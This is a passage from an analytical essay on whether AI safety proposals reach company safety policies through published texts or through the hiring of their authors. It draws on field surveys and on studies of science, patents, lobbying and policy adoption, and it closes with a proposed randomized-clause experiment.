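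So the job had not stopped him from criticising his employer in public, at least on this subject. It may have improved the criticism, since an outsider would have known less about how the company makes these decisions. But four months is a short time, and outsiders cannot see what he decided not to say. A better test will be whether he keeps raising the subjects on which he disagreed with Anthropic before he joined. In November, three months before Anthropic dropped most of its commitment to pause, he had written that a company's freedom to revise an RSP showed the limits of voluntary policies, especially as competition increased.

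Staff elsewhere have had less freedom. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about appearances rather than whether the work was sound. He thought this affected which projects people started, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company will block. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure between 2018 and 2023, but doubted that this would still be true. Brundage also complained about limits on publishing.

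The first employee spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, so it is hard to check his account or know how typical it was. If he is right, authors who take company jobs may never begin some papers they would otherwise have written. Outsiders cannot count those papers, and other companies cannot learn from them. Carlsmith's case is partly an exception, because Anthropic released the constitution for anyone to copy, and he has said he would like other companies to try different approaches.

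### How the community passes on its ideas

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied the people who produce many of these proposals. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". These groups share an interest in extreme risks from AI and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ahmed and her colleagues examined four ways in which the community develops and passes on its ideas:

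- online community-building, through career advice and web forums;
- forecasts of how AI will develop;
- research papers on AI safety;
- prize competitions.

Ahmed and her colleagues open with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows debates on web forums. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models, and keeps reading the community's papers on how to make them safer. Ahmed and her colleagues think real people follow a similar path. If they are right, the influence of texts is hard to separate from the influence of people even at the start of a career, because the student reads the book as a result of joining the group, and people use the forums both to publish ideas and to meet one another.

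Ahmed and her colleagues also argue that the community keeps its influence because its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. This is close to the claim that people bring ideas with them when they move. But members who have moved still read forecasts, papers and many of the forum posts, so they don't have to remember a whole proposal when they join a company.

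The study is descriptive, so it can show that these practices exist and how they support each other, but not how many people each one recruits or whether company policies would be different without them. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed traced the project to 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field heavily and she expected the money to increase its influence. She had kept meeting people who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Their comments are a reason not to assume that everyone who joins was convinced by an argument.

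Ahmed is also a critic of the community. She told Hendrix that policymakers lose time on speculative risks that they could spend on problems with testable solutions. The study appeared in a special issue of a journal whose contributors reviewed each other's papers. One of the editors, Jacob Metcalf, defended the arrangement, saying earlier reviewers had discouraged several authors from writing about power at all. That may be so, but reviewers who share an author's concerns are less likely to notice weak evidence.

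The study by Ahmed and her colleagues describes one network within a larger field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. That would include people who study biased hiring software and have never visited these forums, whom Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left out. Later commentary has sometimes used the study to support a bigger claim. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it for a culture that "drives much of today's research" and policymaking, but a description of four practices cannot establish that much influence.

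Some people inside the field share the concern about insularity. Several interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* listed it among the field's mistakes, although all of them accepted that AI might pose an existential risk. Transformer, which receives most of its funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that researchers, funders and company staff often work in the same few buildings and have close friends or partners in each other's organisations.

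Émile Torres, another contributor to the special issue, goes further and argues that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew out of the same movement. If so, companies that hire safety authors are often selecting people who already share their founders' assumptions. Torres adds that many staff at these companies don't hold such views or don't know where those views came from.

### What drew people into AI safety

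A text can affect a company's policy years later if it draws a reader into the field and that reader joins the company. Open Philanthropy collected some evidence on the first step in late 2020, when it surveyed 217 people, most of them doing or considering work to improve the long-term future. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people its staff or advisers knew and expected to do a lot of good.

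Respondents listed the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do. Among answers that named a particular organisation, person, text or group, roughly 40% of the credit went to organisations and 30% to conversations and other direct contact with specific people. Books, blogs and other content got about 15%, half as much as personal contact, and groups and forums got about 10%.

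But only about 38% of the answers named anything so specific. The others included supportive families, open-minded temperaments and the effective altruism community in general. Writing therefore accounted for about 6% of everything people listed, and direct contact for about 11%. When respondents instead rated a fixed list of 34 influences that left out individual people, writing got 20–30% of the credit. The works of Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer did as well as whole organisations. A few authors can clearly have a large effect through their writing, but most people who write a safety proposal should not expect to.

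The funder ran a similar survey in 2023. Its 329 respondents included employees of AI companies. Asya, one of the funder's grantmakers, published the influences that respondents most often put in their top four without prompting. The table shows the three most common influences and all the named authors.

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation | 66 | 20% |
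| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog | 5 | 2% |

Some respondents may have named two or more of these authors. The share who named at least one of the seven is therefore between 11%, if everyone who named another author also named Yudkowsky, and 32%, if nobody named more than one. The seven are best known for books, blogs and, in Yudkowsky's case, a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. None of them gained this influence through a detailed proposal for company policy. Karnofsky helped to develop such a proposal, but he is last in the table and is listed for a blog about much broader questions.

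The categories also overlap. People can read 80,000 Hours' articles without speaking to an adviser, and university groups give out books. Asya adds several career stories that involve both a text and a person. Someone handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, and he later founded Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Early on, a Harvard student named Gabe received Ord's book *The Precipice* and joined a small group that met weekly in a dining hall to talk about such risks. He later ran the university's AI safety group, and several people eventually convinced him in conversations to join OpenAI.

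Writing can also get its author a job in this field even if few people read it. Ryan, a physics student taking part in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, sent one of its organisers a document on how he would improve the programme. The organisers invited him to join them, and he has helped to lead MATS since late 2022. This is a small but complete case of mediation, though the organiser who received the document already knew him and could give him the authority to carry out his ideas.

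People drawn into the field by a text do not necessarily adopt its author's policies, so it would be a mistake to count them all as successes for the author. Yudkowsky is among the best-known people warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, but Torres told Hendrix that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has credited Yudkowsky with inspiring him and many others to work on building it.

### Memory, loyalty and the people who didn't answer

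The surveys and stories depend on people remembering why they changed direction, often years afterwards. The average respondent in 2020 had first met these ideas at 20. People remember a conversation that led directly to a job more easily than an essay that made the conversation interesting, so the surveys could understate the influence of writing. They could also overstate it, because a famous book makes a better story than a friend's persistence. Ryan had read Yudkowsky's fan fiction at school but did not expect advanced AI soon until he came across the idea again around 2020, through effective altruism. It is hard to say how much the earlier reading influenced him.

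Loyalty can distort the answers too. Open Philanthropy gave some respondents more weight because it expected more from their careers. OpenAI's staff tended to get high weights and to say that their employer had increased the good they could do, so the company ranked well in the weighted results and substantially worse in the unweighted ones. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy, a major funder in their field, could see who wrote each answer. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking.

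Asya reports that 60% of respondents in 2023 named at least one programme or organisation that her own team was funding. She says openly that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and that her post with the results encourages people to take up this kind of work. But the funder chose the respondents and categorised their answers, and she could not share the individual replies, so outsiders can't check how much those choices affected the total. Her career stories came from people she thought were doing important work, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the summaries.

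Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a larger survey whose respondents were not chosen for their promise, had a similar result on personal contact. Personal contacts were the only influence that had affected a majority of respondents, for better or worse. However, the survey covered the whole effective altruism movement, and many people in the movement have nothing to do with AI.

All of these surveys miss the people who read a book about AI risk and forgot it, or went to a workshop and decided against the field. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 results are mainly about successes. Suppose 100,000 people read a book and 50 of them enter the field, while 200 people attend a workshop and 40 of them do. A survey of those 90 people would make the book look slightly more important, even though one in five workshop attendees entered the field and only one in 2,000 readers did. The workshop may also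 have attracted people who had nearly decided to enter the field, some of them because of the book. The survey would have to include people who did not enter the field to reveal any of this.

The surveys also don't show what the drafters of company safety policies had read or whom they had talked to before they started writing, because the questions were about how people had come to their careers.

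## Experiments and statistical studies from science, business and government

Surveys about careers depend on what people remember and are willing to say, but researchers who study inventors, scientists and lobbyists can often use records such as patents, citations and payments. A few have also run experiments in which they randomly chose who received an idea. None of this work is about AI companies, but most of it uses samples far larger than twelve safety policies, and some designs can partly separate the effect of a hire from the reasons for the hire.

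### Building a laser from published papers

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. By summer 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed staff at all seven, and later at five in North America. Success was easy to recognise because a laser either works or doesn't.

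Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve of these links. In four, somebody moved for a long period, for instance on a fellowship or a student placement. The other eight relied on visits and phone calls, so most laboratories didn't need to take anyone on. Similarly, METR's staff advised Anthropic and helped to run tests in 2023 without changing jobs.

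Copying the laser was difficult partly because the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible, and Collins thinks it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Two attempts to learn how to build the laser failed when they relied on someone who had all the details but had never built one. By analogy, a company that wants to test models for dangerous abilities would do better to ask someone who has run such tests than someone who has only read about them.

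But some of the failures came from secrecy. Scientists who feared competition answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that its articles never contained enough for anyone else to build the laser. METR wants companies to copy its work, so its documents should be more useful than the early laser papers. However, even when a later article included scale drawings and part numbers, the American laboratory that tried to follow it still began by phoning the authors.

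Publications did have one clear effect, which was to spread the news that the laser worked. Most of the British scientists first learned this from a short note in *New Scientist*. Anthropic's announcement of its RSP may have similarly shown other developers that a company could publish such a policy and stay in business.

Collins had no comparison group, and he chose to study a new, experimental technique partly because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there. He says the case is untypical of science. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality factor of sapphire. He attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

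### What companies take from a new recruit

Patents allow a larger test because each one names its inventors and cites earlier inventions. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) followed engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. The recruits built on their old employers' inventions more often than colleagues who had never worked for those employers. Hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge when the new employer relied less on its own past technology, when the recruit's expertise was far from the firm's own, and when the recruit worked outside the firm's core business. If AI companies are similar, Anthropic should have gained more new knowledge from hiring Kyle Fish to work on AI welfare than a company would from adding another evaluator to a large team.

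However, a firm might have used a recruit's ideas even without hiring them. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, tried to allow for this. They matched each of 3,976 patents whose inventors later moved to another firm with a patent of the same age and type whose inventor had not moved. They then counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in a pair before and after the move.

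| Citations by the hiring firm, per patent per year | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' earlier patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Matched patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |
| Gap between them | 0.0089 | 0.0335 | +0.0246 |

About a quarter of the 0.0335 gap seen after the move already existed before it, because firms tend to hire people whose work they already use. Looking only at the years after the move would therefore overstate the effect of the hire. The records are good enough to subtract some of this selection effect. With further adjustments, the increase came to 202% of the earlier rate. The final version, Singh and Agrawal (2011), gives 219%. The absolute numbers are small. A firm that hired the inventor of 100 such patents would go from citing them about once or twice a year to about four times a year.

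Singh and Agrawal also asked who was responsible for the extra citations, using 2,543 more strictly matched pairs of patents. The recruit's own new inventions accounted for 46% of the increase, people who had patented with the recruit for 22%, and everyone else at the firm for the remaining 32%. The recruit's share declined only slightly over eight years, although Singh and Agrawal had expected it to shrink quickly as colleagues learned.

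If this holds for safety proposals, a company that hires a proposal's author may gain more from the author applying the idea than from other staff learning it. When the author leaves, the company could lose about half of that gain. Unlike with a patent, though, colleagues have to follow a policy's text whether or not they have absorbed the reasoning behind it. The author's departure should therefore affect how the company interprets a threshold more than whether the threshold stays in the policy. That is roughly what happened at OpenAI, which still applied its rule on critical risks after its heads of preparedness had changed jobs.

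The matching could not remove all selection. A firm might hire an expert just as it turns to a new subject, and the hire would then seem to cause citations that the firm would have made anyway. Singh and Agrawal therefore prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas. Citations are also a rough measure, since patent examiners add many of them.

Knowledge can also flow back to the old employer. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, studied this in the semiconductor industry, where a firm that loses an engineer may learn from the firm that hires them. OpenAI's record fits this pattern, since it lost Anthropic's founders in 2020 and cited Anthropic's policy in 2025. But OpenAI had good reason to read a rival's policy even if nobody there knew the people who wrote it.

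### When scientists move or die

University scientists publish their ideas, so they resemble the people who write safety proposals more than engineers with patents do. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012), in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, traced the careers of 9,483 leading life scientists in the United States, of whom 2,894 moved to a university at least fifty miles away. They compared work that the movers had published before leaving with similar work by scientists who stayed. The table shows how yearly citations to the movers' work from people near the old and new universities changed relative to the matched work.

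| Who cited what | Near the old university | Near the new university |
|---|---|---|
| Articles citing articles (10,249 pairs) | +0.026, within the range of chance | +0.069 |
| Patents citing articles (2,435 pairs) | −0.026 | +0.007, within the range of chance |
| Patents citing patents (1,417 pairs) | −0.121 | +0.041 |

After a scientist moved, academic colleagues at the old university kept citing the scientist's articles, which is good evidence that a published idea can survive without its author nearby. Local inventors cited the scientist's patents less, perhaps because they had needed the scientist's help to turn an invention into a product. But this decline began almost four years before the move, so some scientists may have left because local industry had lost interest in their work. Departures from AI companies raise the same problem, because a company may lose interest in someone's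 work before that person leaves. Miles Brundage, for example, resigned after OpenAI had narrowed his job.

Academics at the new university were already citing the movers more than expected, and these citations began to rise two years before the move. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that people who know a scientist's work are more likely to offer them a job. In these cases, the work probably helped its author get hired, and the author then made it better known.

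After a scientist moved, citations near the new university rose by 0.164 a year for articles from 1995 to 2003, when scientists could easily read papers online, and by 0.046 a year for older articles. Azoulay and colleagues warn that other things changed between those periods, but the result counts against the idea that an author's presence matters only where documents are hard to get. Anyone at an AI company can download METR's proposals in seconds, but whether they think to do so and take the proposals seriously may still depend on who works near them.

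Early deaths give a cleaner test than job moves because scientists usually choose when to move. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that after a star scientist died, collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5 to 10% and stayed lower. The loss depended on how close a collaborator's subject was to the star's, and not on whether they worked in the same place or knew each other well. This counts against a version of the personal channel in which contact itself has most of the effect. The collaborators seem to have lost a source of ideas in their subject.

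*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published fewer articles in the field, but other scientists published markedly more. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of their articles became highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader of the field. A respected author inside an AI company might likewise unintentionally discourage colleagues from proposing alternatives. Counting only the ideas that such a person brings in would miss this drawback.

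### Contacts and expertise in lobbying

Someone who joins a company brings both knowledge and relationships, and it is usually hard to tell which changed a decision. Lobbying in Washington offers a way to separate the two, because a lobbyist who used to work for a senator loses a valuable contact but keeps the same skills when that senator leaves office.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. Revenue fell within six months and did not recover. An earlier version of the paper puts the loss at about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The study used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008, when 233 lobbyists who had been congressional staff had a former employer leave Congress, a senator in 88 cases. The researchers compared them with lobbyists whose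 former employers were still in office, and allowed for changes in each party's fortunes in each chamber.

The loss was greatest for lobbyists whose senator had sat on a powerful committee, such as the one that handles taxes. Lobbyists whose former employers had not sat on one showed no clear loss. Links to members of the House of Representatives, who individually have less power than senators, were also worth less. Clients were evidently paying for access to someone with authority, as well as for whatever the lobbyist knew.

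Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 people. They treated a lobbyist's campaign donations to a politician as a sign of contact, and counted lobbyists as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists with links to that politician tended to move from health to defence too, whereas a pure specialist would have stayed with health.

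Expertise mattered as well. Politicians mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own side, but they were more willing to deal with an opponent who was an expert. Clients paid extra for both expertise and connections, though more consistently for connections. When an issue became urgent in Congress, its specialists did not earn more, because other lobbyists started working on it. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that contacts are scarcer than knowledge.

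These lobbying studies have some of the strongest designs in this literature, but they measure what clients pay, and a client can pay for access that changes nothing. Lobbyists also work for people who want something from a politician, while most people who write safety proposals want a company to restrain itself. The closest parallel is an outside adviser whose only contact at a company is one sympathetic executive. If that executive left, the lobbying results suggest that the company might stop consulting the adviser, even though the adviser would know as much as before. An adviser who had explained the proposal to several departments would be less vulnerable to one person's departure.

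Former officials also lobby government agencies, which write detailed rules much as a safety team does. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) argue in *The Limits of the Revolving Door* that lobbying agencies has a steep learning curve, which keeps many groups from having any influence. Knowing how an organisation makes its rules may therefore help more with agencies than with Congress. Karnofsky's year of work on Anthropic's policy probably drew on both his knowledge of the company's procedures and his family ties to its leaders.

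### Experiments with texts

Experiments are easier with published texts than with hires, because a publisher can choose at random which texts to release. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2018), Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley commissioned new encyclopedia articles on scientific topics that Wikipedia did not cover, then published a randomly chosen half. The language of later scientific papers was closer to the published articles than to the withheld ones. Thompson and Hanley estimated that, across Wikipedia as a whole, its influence on papers accounts for about a third of the resemblance between articles and later papers. The rest has other causes, such as both covering the same new discovery.

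That fraction is a reason for caution when comparing company policies with METR's samples, because most of a resemblance may come from common causes even where the text has a real effect. The articles did have a real effect, though, and it did not require their authors to meet anyone.

Thompson and four colleagues repeated the design with judges in *Trial by Internet* (2022). They prepared more than 150 Wikipedia articles on Irish Supreme Court decisions and published a randomly chosen half. Judges cited the decisions with published articles over 20% more often, and the wording of their judgments showed traces of the articles. A drafter at an AI company with a policy due before a summit has a reason to look for existing proposals, much as a judge has a reason to look for precedents. However, the articles helped judges find and describe decisions that were already law, so the experiment did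 not test whether an article could persuade a court to accept a new and expensive duty.

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini tested whether research changes what governments do, using two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In the other, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

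Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a proposal become policy. It shows that information alone can be enough for some adopters, without anyone joining the mayor's staff. However, the mayors heard about the letters at a session with a presenter, so the experiment does not separate the effect of reading from that of brief personal contact. The policy was also very easy to adopt. A reminder letter costs little, brings in money and offends few people, and a mayor can order one without much help.

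Organisations often fail to make even easy changes. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with a national team of behavioural scientists. Most tested small changes to letters and other messages. Although the cities had their own evidence and had worked directly with experts, they adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases. Adoption depended most on whether the trial had changed a message that the city already sent. Cities kept 67% of those changes, compared with 12% where the trial had introduced a new message. Stronger evidence did not make adoption much more likely.

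DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mostly to inertia, since a revised letter goes out again the next year without anyone having to decide anything. Their trials did not randomly assign which messages were new, so cities may have cared more about the old ones. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that a safety proposal has a better chance if it amends a document the company already revises than if it calls for a new procedure. Anthropic had revised its RSP eight times by July 2026, and each revision was a chance to make such an amendment.

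### Where the results conflict

Scientists and judges picked up ideas from an encyclopedia, while the laser builders could not learn from papers, but these results are compatible because the tasks were so different. A chemist who borrows a description from Wikipedia already knows how to do chemistry. The laser builders lacked the skill they needed, and researchers had deliberately left things out of some of the papers.

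The findings on lobbying and science are harder to reconcile. Lobbyists lost revenue almost at once when their contact left, but academics went on citing scientists who had moved elsewhere. One likely reason is that only a senator can make that senator's decisions, whereas any reader can use a published finding. If so, personal ties should matter most where only a few people can approve a proposal. Very few people at AI companies have that authority, so the lobbying results are probably a better guide to whether a company accepts a burdensome commitment, and the science results are probably a better guide to whether its staff know about an idea.

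Both studies of hiring found evidence of selection. Firms cited recruits' patents unusually often before hiring them, and universities did the same with scientists' articles. An employer's use of a recruit's ideas may therefore not result from the hire. This caution also applies to Karnofsky's move, since Anthropic already had an RSP when it hired him.

### How far the findings transfer to AI companies

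A safety policy contains several kinds of material, and no single study is a good model for all of them. The table compares what people adopted in some of these studies with the most similar part of a policy.

| Study | What people adopted | Could a reader learn it from a text? | Cost to the adopter | Nearest part of a safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | A working laser | No, in practice | Days or weeks of work; £500 to £2,000 for equipment | Tests for dangerous abilities |
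| Singh and Agrawal | Patented inventions | Partly | Varied | Technical safeguards, such as classifiers |
| Thompson and Hanley | Descriptions of scientific ideas | Yes | Almost nothing | Definitions and wording |
| Hjort and colleagues | Tax reminder letters | Yes | Low, and they bring in money | Regular public reports |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Changes to city messages | Yes | Low | Amendments to an existing policy |

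Nothing in the table closely matches a commitment to pause. It has little tacit content, since an executive can understand it from one sentence, but it could cost a frontier developer billions of dollars and its market position. Nobody has run an experiment in which a text persuaded organisations to accept anything so expensive, and the mayors' 10 percentage points give no reason to expect that one would. Hiring an expert for their know-how wouldn't obviously help either, because a company doesn't need more know-how to promise a pause. The lobbying studies are more relevant, because a costly promise needs the agreement of a few powerful people, and someone they trust has a better chance of getting it, though that person can also use the same access to get the promise removed.

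The history of the RSP fits this division fairly well. The tests for autonomous replication reached Anthropic through close contact, while the general structure spread to companies with no known link to its authors. Replacing the pause commitment took a well-connected insider. But the match is only modest support, because it is easy to find a study that fits a case when the outcome is already known.

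A small group also writes a safety policy, so averages are a poor guide. Singh and Agrawal's 46% is an average over thousands of patents. If three or four people draft a company's policy, one recruit could be responsible for nearly all of a change or none of it. Family ties, a founder's convictions or poor test results could matter more than anything these studies measured.

### Designs that could work with twelve companies

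There are also too few AI companies for a simple experiment. Suppose 30% of companies would adopt a practice anyway, and learning about it raised that to 40%, a gain like the one among the Brazilian mayors. A study would need about 350 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a researcher split the twelve companies with published policies into two groups of six, the result would be statistically significant only if one group had at least five more adopters than the other. The companies also read each other's policies, so an idea given to one group would soon reach the other.

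Thompson and Hanley's design avoids much of this problem because it randomises pieces of text instead of organisations. METR could write 60 clauses for a safety policy, sort them into 30 pairs of similar quality and cost, and publish one clause from each pair at random. A year or two later, someone who did not know which clauses METR had published could look for all 60 in the companies' policies. Suppose in 12 pairs only the published clause had appeared, and in 2 pairs only the withheld one, because a company had thought of it independently. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

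Copying between companies would be less of a problem here, because the question would be whether a clause had reached any company at all. The result would cover every route by which the text had an effect, so it would not show whether a company had read the text or hired its author. To help separate the two, a researcher could borrow Singh and Agrawal's method by listing specific ideas from an author's earlier writing, matching them with ideas from authors who never joined a company, and counting how many of each appeared in successive versions of the policy before and after the hire. Anthropic's nine versions would be enough to try this.

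To run the experiment with clauses, METR's staff would have to avoid mentioning the withheld clauses when they advised companies, even if a company needed one. They might reasonably refuse to withhold a clause about weapons or model theft. A year's delay would probably do little harm for clauses about how often to publish a report or whom to notify of a change.
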